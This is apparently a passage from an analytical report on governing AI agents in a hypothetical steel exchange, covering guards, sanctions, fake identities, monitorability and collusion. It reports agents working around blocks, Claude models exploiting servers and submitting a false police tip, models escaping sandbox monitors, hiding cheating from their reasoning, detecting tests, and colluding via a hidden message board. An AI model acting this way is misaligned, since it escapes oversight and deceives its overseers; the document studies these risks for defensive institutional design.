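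A hard limit can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the software reduced any request above 30 to 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise their own payoff, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, and seven were when it was visible. When the agents were told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 with the limit hidden to 16 with it visible. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both visible-limit counts to zero. The effect is small, but the operator of the price-quote server should probably expect some agents to treat the limit of sixty queries a minute as an allowance.

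### Why the written rule worked here and not in the Cournot market

In the Cournot market, a written ban on collusion barely changed what the agents did. They had a stronger incentive to break the rule than the agent with the file, which gave up only one point in ten by asking for approval. A firm that helped divide the market earned about a quarter more than it did by competing, and no permitted strategy earned as much.

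The forbidden act was also much clearer in the POLIS study. Sending a file to Beta is a single event, and the detailed prompt listed the edits that do not lift the restriction. Dividing a market is harder to recognise because it is a pattern of behaviour. Making 60 units of a firm's cheaper product and none of the other is not wrong in itself, and an agent can easily regard it as sensible specialisation.

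The firms also had more time, since they watched each other over many rounds and could gradually begin to collude, while the agent with the file had at most six actions. That agent also made every decision alone, because an episode ended as soon as a capable specialist received the file, so no other agent could tempt it or reward it for going along.

In the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, most models obeyed a firmly worded rule that carried no penalty, although breaking it would have saved nearly half the price. The forbidden act was clear, and the agent made only one purchase. Of these explanations, this suggests that the clarity of the act and the length of the task matter more than the size of the incentive, although the three experiments used different models and prompts.

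Researchers could test this by giving the Cournot firms an exact rule, such as a minimum of 20 units of each product. If the agents obeyed it, vagueness was probably the main problem with the original ban. The market's software could also enforce a rule this exact by rejecting any plan that broke it. But the firms could still raise the price as much as before by cutting both products by 18%, which would keep them above 20 units of each. A rule precise enough for software to enforce often misses some of the conduct it was meant to prevent.

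### What agents do after a block

When either POLIS guard blocked an action, it returned control to the agent, which could then try something else. Under the provenance guard, 44 of the 51 blocked episodes ended in a safe completion and none in a violation. The local guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 episodes. Agents finished safely in 22 of these, but in eight they still got the file to Beta. The local guard failed in 22 episodes overall, and in the other 14 it never blocked anything, so the operator would have seen no sign of trouble in its log.

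These agents always had a decent alternative, approval, which had a payoff of 9, and the guard saw every action. Neither condition is guaranteed on real networks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of actions that its Claude models sometimes took there: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

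In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence. They resemble the eight episodes in which agents got past the local guard after it had blocked them. The report establishes that models do this, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

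It can be hard to define the forbidden action in advance. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. A block on all web forms would have prevented this, but would also have stopped the model from using a search box. A narrower block needs a way to recognise sensitive forms.

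Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. Rijo writes that the tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but a persistent agent may try a different workaround next time. As well as blocking actions, the company is changing how it trains its models.

Operators have to decide whether a blocked agent may carry on. In August, Anthropic described a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If the local guard in the POLIS study had ended every task at the first block, it would have prevented eight violations but lost 22 safe completions. With the provenance guard, the same policy would have lost 44 safe completions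 and prevented no violations. Ending the task is worth the lost completions only if the guard misses some violations, and operators seldom know whether it does.

A checkpoint that misses some forbidden actions is less safe when agents can keep trying. If it misses 2% of them and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 6% chance of getting through at least once, and an agent that tries fifty times has a 64% chance. A block with no further consequence gives the agent little reason to stop trying, so the exchange might allow two refusals and suspend the agent at the third until a person has looked at the log. Honest agents also make mistakes, like the buyer that bid for 0 tonnes, so the first refusal should explain what the agent may do instead.

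Sometimes an agent has no permitted alternative. A purchasing agent ordered to buy forty tonnes today, when no seller has that much, can only fail or break a rule. Its principal can make rule-breaking less likely by accepting "I could not do this" as a valid outcome, as the reviewers in Waites's document system did when they approved an honest refusal.

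## Who bears the penalty when agents can be copied, renamed or replaced?

Suspending an agent achieves little if its owner can quickly start another under a new name. Sanctions on people mostly avoid this problem because the person punished remains the same person. A trader who loses her licence still has the same name, the same savings and a memory of what happened, and she can't send a copy of herself to work in her place.

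The exchange treats an account as "the agent". A program controls the account and sends prompts to a model. The owner can restart the program with an empty memory, so that the new instance has no record of the fine. The owner can run fifty instances at once, so suspending one leaves forty-nine that would probably do the same thing in the same situation. The owner can also register a new account and leave the bad record with the old one. The agent itself has no money to lose unless somebody gives it some.

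Copying does help the operator in one way, because an instance that breaks a norm provides evidence about every other instance with the same model and prompt. The operator could then suspend them all, but the steel exchange would first have to make firms disclose which model and prompt their agents use.

### The price of a new name

Economists studied the renaming problem among people on the early web. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive if anyone can drop a bad reputation by changing names.

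Suppose a steel seller with a clean record makes a profit of €300 a week. In any week, it could take a €5,000 advance and ship nothing. Every fraud becomes public, and no buyer deals with that name again. If the seller can't change its name and expects to trade for two more years, a fraud would cost it about €31,000 in future profit, which is more than the €5,000 it would gain. But if buyers treat a new name as well as an established one, the seller can register again after each fraud and take €5,000 every week without losing any future business.

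Buyers can fix this by making new sellers ship first and wait for their money. Say this costs a seller €200 a week for 26 weeks. A newcomer then has no advance to steal, and an established seller that commits fraud has to start again as a newcomer at a cost of €5,200, slightly more than it stole. Unfortunately, honest newcomers bear the same cost, which Friedman and Resnick describe as paying their dues.

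Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. In their model, a large number of players meet at random, live for a limited time, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. The result depends on the mistakes, because without them traders could welcome every newcomer, threaten to stop trusting all newcomers after a single fraud, and never have to carry out the threat. But a mistake, such as a lost shipment, would eventually trigger it.

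An exchange, unlike a crowd of anonymous traders, can charge for a new name. With an entry fee of €5,200, buyers can safely pay newcomers in advance from the first day, but the fee keeps out any firm that expects to earn less than that. A refundable deposit of the same size, which the seller forfeits for fraud, costs an honest seller only about €260 a year at 5% interest. These figures assume that every fraud is detected. If only half are, the deterrence condition requires a new name to cost at least €10,000.

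A waiting period alone is useless as dues for AI agents. If the exchange only makes new accounts wait 26 weeks, an owner can register fifty names on the same day, leave them idle and use them up one at a time. A person could do this too, but maintaining fifty identities would take some effort. The dues therefore have to impose a burden for each name.

### One owner with a hundred votes

An owner can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Peer-to-peer networks protect themselves against a faulty computer by relying on several at a time, but that protection disappears if one computer can pose as most of the others. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources. For example, if a network made every identity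 solve a computing puzzle, a participant with a hundred times the usual computing power could support about a hundred identities.

Several of the exchange's institutions depend on counting agents. Members may vote on the query limit for the price server, and buyers may choose sellers by the number of good reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, describes an agent that registers four identities and uses three of them to praise the fourth. The report also cites security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety agents each. Where each agent gets a vote, a person running ninety agents has ninety votes, even though running that many isn't an attack.

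The deposit that deterred fraud is a much weaker deterrent here. A hundred extra names would tie up €520,000 in deposits, but that costs the owner only €26,000 a year in interest, and the owner gets the deposits back unless somebody notices the scheme.

Certification works better, though it is laborious. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the certifier must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. An exchange with a thousand corporate members can manage this, because it would want to see their registration papers anyway. It can still let a firm run fifty agents, as long as those agents share one vote and one reputation.

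### Sending the bill to the owner

Once the exchange knows which firm an agent belongs to, it can penalise the firm, whichever of the fifty instances broke the norm. The firm keeps its name, bank account and memory when it restarts its agents.

But some firms can't pay for all the harm their agents might cause, so they have too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. Suppose a firm has €50,000 in assets, and its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €1 million in damage. A €2,000 safety check would halve that chance, preventing €10,000 of expected harm. But the firm can't lose more than its €50,000, so it skips the check, which would save it only €500.

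An owner can also create this situation on purpose by setting up a separate company for each agent and keeping almost no assets in it. If the company gets into trouble, the owner lets it fail and forms another. Forming a company costs more than opening a user account, but where it is cheap enough, tying agents to legal owners doesn't solve the problem of cheap pseudonyms, because owners can discard companies instead of accounts.

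A deposit solves the problem if it is as large as the harm, but few of the exchange's members could afford to deposit €1 million. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost. An insurer that breaks even would charge this firm €20,000 a year without the safety check and €10,000 with it, so the firm would save €10,000 in premiums by spending €2,000 on the check. This only works if the insurer can tell whether the firm runs the check. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the firm again has no reason to run the check.

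Withdrawing access works even on an owner with no money. But it can't compensate anyone for past damage, and an owner who can get a new name can regain access. It also has to take effect everywhere at once. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent read its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A suspension could fail in the same way if other traders checked an agent's standing only when they first met it.

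### Who would have to build this

Tomašev and colleagues combine most of these measures in their design for agent markets. Each agent has a cryptographic identifier in a central directory, and the market verifies its owner's legal identity before the agent may trade. Agents created by other agents must meet the same requirements, so an agent can't use a disposable helper to misbehave on its behalf. Before taking on a high-consequence task, an agent places a deposit in escrow. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance pool. The market can also revoke the agent's credentials and freeze its deposit.

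The weak part of this plan is that the overseer has to judge the aims of an unverified agent to decide whether it was malicious and should lose its deposit. It would be easier to have the agent lose the deposit if a specified event occurs, such as steel not arriving by Friday. An honest seller would then sometimes lose its deposit because a lorry broke down, but it could insure against that.

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share, and identify who can act on each risk. A single organisation can issue every identity itself. In a shared marketplace, the platform has to provide identities that any member can check, and members have to sign records of what their agents did. A signature doesn't prove that the action happened, but it prevents the member from later disowning the record.

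Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but the open internet has no issuer that most parties would trust to identify everyone's agents. A commercial platform can vouch for the agents it hosts but has no reason to vouch for one that somebody runs at home. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but report that none has taken on the job. Revoking credentials is also awkward without a central provider. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

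The table lists what the main proposals would require. The first four rows come from Tomašev and colleagues and the last two from Reid and colleagues.

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Market operator | Verify owners and keep the directory |
| Deposit | Owner and overseer | Lock up money; decide when the owner loses it |
| Insurance | Insurers | Set premiums by risk and turn away agents without adequate controls |
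| Liability for joint harm | Lawmakers | Create a counterpart to company law for groups of agents |
| Shared records | Every member of the market | Sign logs of its own agents' actions |
| Identity on the open internet | Standards body and government | Fund and run an issuer that strangers trust |

Some of this already exists where there is an obvious person to bill. Reid and colleagues mention Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders can authorise an AI agent to buy things, and the merchant and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase. The agent needs no assets or reputation of its own because it spends on a known person's card.

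### Can responsibility always be divided?

Official frameworks also assign responsibility to people or organisations. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends making humans meaningfully accountable, and the EU's AI Act places duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that such accountability is mathematically impossible for some systems.

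They consider people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. If something goes wrong, they want to divide responsibility among the participants under four conditions:

- Only participants whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
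- Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
- At least one participant's share exceeds some minimum.
- The shares add up to 100%.

They then measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of the information in its beliefs is independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the result for the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. According to their central lemma, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *k* participants, their shares then add up to at most *k*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever

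*a* > 1 − 1/*k*

For a loop of three, the threshold is two thirds. If *a* is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is left over. Nobody outside the loop can bear it, because nobody outside it affected the outcome.

The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what the agent does independently, although a weaker condition on information can replace this assumption. The feedback in the loop must die down, so that the participants settle into one equilibrium. Finally, a participant must be able to foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if that participant has some effect on it.

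Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three systems, none of which exceeds the threshold as first set up. The hospital has an *a* of 0.175 and a group of trading agents has 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667. The trading system exceeds it only after they increase the agents' autonomy. The third system, a government office, has no loop because officials review all AI output and send nothing back. They also simulated 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that the results only confirm that the formulas agree with each other. Nobody has measured *a* in a real deployment.

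The condition on foresight is a more basic problem, because it wrongly ties how responsible someone is for an outcome to how likely the outcome was. If a person knowingly takes a 1% risk of burning down a warehouse, with no AI and nobody else involved, and the warehouse burns down, the condition allows that person at most 1% of the responsibility. There is nobody else to bear the other 99%, so the four conditions conflict even when only one human is involved.

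The lemma also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that participants have limited information about what the autonomous agents will do, but this doesn't support their conclusion that participants must give the outcome a low probability. If a trading loop loses money 95% of the time, anyone who knows its record can foresee a loss with 95% confidence without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning.

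So the theorem is a poor guide to when accountability breaks down, though it does identify a real choice. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that it is always possible to assign full responsibility by dropping the conditions on causation and foresight, and the law often drops at least the foresight condition. Under strict liability, an owner pays for the damage whether or not the owner could have foreseen it. The steel exchange's membership contract could likewise make each firm pay for whatever its agents do. The exchange would still have to prove which agents did what, which is especially hard for joint wrongs such as price-fixing.

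### Rules for a loss that nobody can trace

The exchange needs a rule, fixed in advance, for losses it can't trace to anyone, and agents will adapt to that rule. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters by keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only who loses when the group fails.

In Chen's experiment, three agents share 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to contribute a target amount to a common fund. If the fund is still short after a round, a rule determines which agents, if any, are eliminated. If it is short at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated. The experiment used all 19 ways of dividing the 12 units into whole numbers and targets from 1 to 12, giving 228 contexts. Seven populations, each running on a different model, played 33,924 games under five rules. The table shows the average share of agents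 eliminated in four of the populations.

| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% | 13% |
| One agent by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% | 13% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% | 16% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% | 29% |

Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven populations. For Gemini 3 Pro, eliminating the richest was much safer, but it was the worst rule for four other populations. An operator who tested the rules on one model could easily pick the wrong rule for another.

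Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any population in any context. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If everyone contributes nothing in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated, and the other two can still reach the target afterwards with their 11 units. One agent wrote that contributing nothing would ensure that agent A remained the poorest and was eliminated.

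Chen then removed the sentence that named the poorest agent as the loser, but kept the rule in force. This test used only GPT-5.1, in 17 contexts. In single-round games, removing the sentence cut the poorest agent's elimination rate from 81% to 22% and raised average contributions from 29% to 129% of the target. The usual prompt told agents to survive and become the richest, which invites ruthlessness. But when agents in three-round games were given a cooperative goal instead, the poorest was still eliminated 68% of the time, compared with 87% under the usual prompt.

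Chen concludes that naming the loser, not the payoffs, drives the targeting. The payoffs were identical, but agents without the sentence naming the loser didn't know what they were, so they couldn't plan to sacrifice the poorest member. The three-round games fit this simpler explanation. Without the sentence, the poorest agent was eliminated in 65% of them, because agents saw who went first and worked out the rule. Keeping an exchange's loss rule secret would therefore delay the targeting only briefly, and it would make it harder for honest members to know what they had agreed to.

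The agents in Chen's game can't talk to each other, and the only possible loss is elimination. Chen therefore did not test splitting the loss among members in proportion to their trade, which is probably the first rule an exchange would try. Chen recommends testing any such rule on the models it will apply to, and testing again whenever a model changes. To follow this advice, the steel exchange would have to either require members to report every change of model or repeat the tests on a fixed schedule.

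## Which violations can a monitor detect?

Fines, suspensions and forfeited deposits depend on somebody noticing the breach. Most early research on normative systems assumed that monitors notice every breach. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) instead studied what a monitor can check if it sees only part of what happens.

### Histories that look the same

A history is everything that happened in a run of the system, whether or not anyone recorded it. Two histories can look identical to a monitor that sees only part of them. If one breaks a norm and the other keeps it, the monitor can't tell whether a violation took place. A monitor can therefore fully check a norm only if no violating history looks the same to it as a compliant one.

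Suppose the steel exchange holds sealed-bid auctions. An agent may open the file of rival bids after it has bid, to check the result, but an agent that has opened the file must not bid afterwards. The order log records who bid and the access log records who opened the file. An agent that does each thing at most once can produce these histories:

| What the agent did | Allowed? | Order log | Access log |
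|---|---|---|---|
| Only bid | Yes | Bid | Nothing |
| Only opened the file | Yes | Nothing | Opened |
| Bid, then opened the file | Yes | Bid | Opened |
| Opened the file, then bid | No | Bid | Opened |

The violation looks the same as an ordinary bid in the order log and the same as a harmless look at the file in the access log. An operator who combines the logs can rule out both of those, but still can't tell whether the agent opened the file before or after bidding. That requires both logs to record times from the same clock, which makes all four histories distinguishable and the norm fully monitorable. Bulling and colleagues investigate this kind of repair, which combines several weak monitors into an ideal one.

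A monitor that perfectly detects violations of one norm may be unable to detect violations of another. Even with a shared clock, these two logs can't show whether an agent opened the file and passed the contents to a different bidder.

### Enforcing the nearest rule that can be checked

Better records may be too expensive or impossible to get. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) keeps the monitor and changes the norm. It describes a monitor as a list of conditions that the monitor can check at each moment in a history. In one example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The closest norm the camera can enforce is a ban on driving at 80.

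To find the closest monitorable norm in the general case, Alechina and colleagues rewrite each part of the original using only conditions the monitor can check, and resolve any uncertainty in the agent's favour. A rewritten prohibition applies only when its condition has certainly been met, covers only acts that are certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as its deadline might have arrived. A rewritten obligation is satisfied by anything that might fulfil the original. They prove that the rewritten norm never flags an agent that complied with the original, and that any other monitorable norm with this property misses at least as many violations. Computing the rewritten norm can take exponential time, though a designer would seldom have to repeat the computation.

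The approach lets through every violation that the monitor can't be sure of. Drivers going 70 mph aren't sanctioned, and they may learn this, because Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are actually in force. With unverified agents, that amounts to telling each one how far it can go without being sanctioned. The closest monitorable norm can even forbid nothing. This happens if the exchange has only its order log, because every early look at the file leads to a bid that seems ordinary.

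An operator can also make the norm stricter. If the exchange has both logs but no shared clock, it could forbid an agent to open the file and bid in the same auction, in either order. The logs are enough to check this rule, which covers every violation of the old one. Alechina and colleagues' definition excludes such a change, because the exchange could fine an agent that kept the original norm. But if the exchange announces the new rule in advance, agents lose only the chance to check a result after bidding. When the violation is serious and the lost freedom is small, that seems better than letting violators go.

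### Two false alarms for every real one

A speed camera that can't distinguish 60 from 70 can still detect 80 reliably, but a language model that reads thousands of order histories will sometimes misread the evidence in them. When most agents are honest, even a low error rate can mean that many of the agents it flags did nothing wrong.

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agents, 1% of which are breaking a norm. It flags 95% of the violators and 2% of the compliant agents. That gives 95 true alerts from the 100 violators and 198 false ones from the 9,900 compliant agents, so about two in three alerts are false.

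If every alert leads to a fine, the fine keeps 93% of its deterrent force (95% minus 2%), but honest firms are fined too. If the errors are independent from week to week, a compliant agent has a 65% chance of at least one wrongful fine within a year, and an exchange that suspends agents at their third alert in a year will suspend about 850 that did nothing wrong. The errors may well not be independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags one firm's unusual but lawful way of trading will probably flag it again the next week. That firm could reach its third alert within a month.

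So an alert justifies an investigation but is a poor reason to punish. At twenty minutes each, the 293 alerts would take the exchange about 98 hours a week to review. A second monitor with the same error rates would reduce them to 90 true alerts and 4 false ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind for the company's own agents. Probes that read a model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

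The rarer the violation, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If one of the 10,000 agents is trying to empty the settlement account, the monitor will produce about 200 false alerts and at most one true one. The exchange can't suspend 201 firms to stop one of them, but it could hold each suspicious payment for an hour while somebody checks it, since a mistaken hold is easy to undo.

These calculations all assume that the operator knows the detection rate. Reviewers can count false alerts, but they don't see the violations that the monitor misses. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended, real-world traffic.

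### What a language-model monitor can read

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For a language-model agent, this evidence is mostly a record of its actions, its messages and the reasoning it writes before acting.

Actions are the most trustworthy of these, provided the institution records them itself. An agent can't keep its bid out of the exchange's order log. But a log of actions doesn't contain the agent's reasons, and a capable agent may reach a forbidden result through steps that look ordinary. AISI tested this by having models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports the results. In the least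 protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name. Mythos refused in 64% of all its runs, so about 16% of them ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions.

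Messages are weaker evidence, because an agent writes them to get something from the reader. The message "The steel has shipped" proves only that the seller sent it. A monitor can check the claim against the delivery record. It can also catch agents that discuss a violation openly, as long as they write in a language that people can read. Redwood Research (2026) warns that agents could rapidly become much harder to monitor if they were able to send one another a model's internal numerical states instead of text. The exchange can refuse to carry anything except text, but it doesn't control what its members' agents send one another elsewhere.

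Monitoring agents one at a time also catches less when a harmful task is divided among several of them, because each part can look harmless by itself.

An agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can reveal what its actions don't, such as a plan to break a rule. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this reasoning outperformed monitors that read only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The exchange would seldom see the reasoning, because it stays with whoever runs the model. A member could hand over its agent's reasoning, but the exchange would need the model's provider to confirm that nobody had edited it.

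Even an unedited chain of thought can omit evidence of a violation. When AISI tested models for cheating, meaning completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means, every model tried it. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and did not reliably report it when asked. This is partly because models can do substantial reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. If a model can plan a violation of similar difficulty in the same way, its chain of thought may contain no trace of the plan.

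A model might also write its reasoning with the monitor in mind. This seemed a distant problem in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content they had been told to omit, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models with explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The greater control is unlikely to be temporary, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes it partly to reinforcement learning and to training on text that models wrote, and developers rely on both. The paper also predicts that models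 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Reading a model's internal activity directly is not yet mature enough to fall back on, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). Researchers are also trying this method as a way to detect collusion.

### What happens when a penalty falls on the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from rival laboratories, calls the monitoring of reasoning a "fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that training a model on its written reasoning may make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by penalising a model during training when its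 reasoning revealed an intent to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the intent and kept cheating, so counting only the plans to cheat in its reasoning would have wrongly suggested an improvement. They therefore advise developers against applying strong training pressure directly to written reasoning.

An institution could produce the same effect without training any model. Suppose the exchange fined every agent whose reasoning mentioned a plan to break a rule. Firms would switch to models that drew fewer fines, and some of those would break rules without writing about it. The exchange would do better to investigate when it finds a suspicious passage, and to fine agents only for what they did. This would weaken the pressure to hide plans but not remove it, because firms would still prefer models that are investigated less often.

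### When the agent suspects a test

Operators usually estimate a monitor's detection rate by staging violations and counting how many it catches. The estimate applies to real violations only if agents behave the same way in staged cases as in real ones. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

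The 96% is alarming, but how much it undermines the tests depends on how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it suspects a test 96% of the time there too, the suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart, and it may behave in deployment much as it did in the test. If it suspects one only 5% of the time, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour during ordinary work. AISI is similarly cautious about its tests of whether models undermine safety research, because it can't rule out that awareness of being evaluated changed the results.

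*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This overall trend is clearer than any single figure. If an institution bases its penalties on this year's detection rate, they may be too low next year.

### Seeing more, and what it costs

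The theory recommends shared logs, since two records on one clock can be enough to determine whether a norm was violated when neither is enough alone. An operator with a limited budget must choose which records to keep. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study this choice for monitors that each cover part of a system and have a price. Ranking the monitors one by one isn't enough, because in the sealed-bid auction the order log is useless for monitoring the norm unless the exchange also buys the access log.

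Besides needing storage, a pooled log holds every member's bids in one place, which makes it worth stealing. Sellers who could read it would also find it easier to keep prices high together. And the log is useless unless somebody examines it. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for those evaluations.

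Random audits can detect violations that no log captures, but they are better at catching repeated violations than at preventing a single disaster. The exchange could pick 2% of its agents each week and check everything about their trades, including whether the steel is in the warehouse. An agent that breaks a norm every week has a 65% chance of being audited within a year, but one that breaks it once has only a 2% chance of being audited that week. If audits were the only means of detection, a violation worth 40 to the agent would need a penalty of 2,000 to deter it.

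Auditors can also measure what the monitor misses, though slowly. In the example with 10,000 agents, the monitor leaves 9,707 unflagged, and 5 of those are violators. Auditors who picked unflagged agents at random would need about 1,600 audits, on average, to find the first violator. Testing the monitor with staged violations takes much less work, but agents may recognise them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's agents and would detect an agent running out of control. The developer would have to give outsiders access to some of its most sensitive systems.

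Whistleblowers may know things that no record contains. For example, an agent that receives an improper offer through a private channel can report it. It is unclear how far operators can count on such reports. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face case tried to report or stop the others, perhaps because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless already looking for a way to cheat. A reward would encourage reports, including false ones. If each of the 9,900 compliant agents filed one mistaken report a year, reviewers would have another 190 cases a week. The exchange could ask for a small deposit with each report and return it if the report proves true, but this would also discourage honest agents that saw something and can't prove it.

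Finally, the operator can limit what agents can do unobserved. AISI did this after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. The institute paused its riskiest tests while it made the changes, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. It had allowed internet access to give agents the tools a real attacker would have, so tighter limits may make the tests less realistic. The exchange would face a similar tradeoff if it cut its members' agents off from every outside site during an auction. The agents would have fewer ways to arrange their bids in private, but they also couldn't find out that a seller's mill had shut down that morning.

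## What happens when agents collude?

Agents collude when they coordinate to benefit themselves or their goals at the expense of those the rules protect, as when two buyers secretly agree not to bid against each other. Rules designed for individuals often miss collusion. Suppose ten sellers on the steel exchange each sell 1,000 tonnes a week. If one raises its price by €20 a tonne, buyers go to the other nine, so an operator who works out what each agent could gain by acting alone finds nothing to deter. If all ten raise prices together and buyers still need the steel, each earns another €20,000 a week.

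Colluding agents can also share the cost of hiding. Suppose each of ten sellers in a cartel gains €20,000 a week, and the exchange has a 40% chance each week of proving the case and fining each seller €60,000. The expected fine is €24,000, which exceeds the gain. But if the sellers can halve the chance of proof by spending €30,000 a week on concealment, each pays €3,000, the expected fine falls to €12,000, and each comes out €5,000 ahead. A lone violator with the same gain would have to pay the full €30,000, which is more than the violation earns.

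Colluders can pay one another too. A small fine may be enough to stop an agent from leaking sealed bids if it gains nothing from the leak itself, but not if a bidder that gains €50,000 from the leak offers the agent a share.

### How high prices last without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages. In tacit collusion, each seller watches the others' prices and responds to any cut with a price war, and the prospect of that war keeps them all from cutting.

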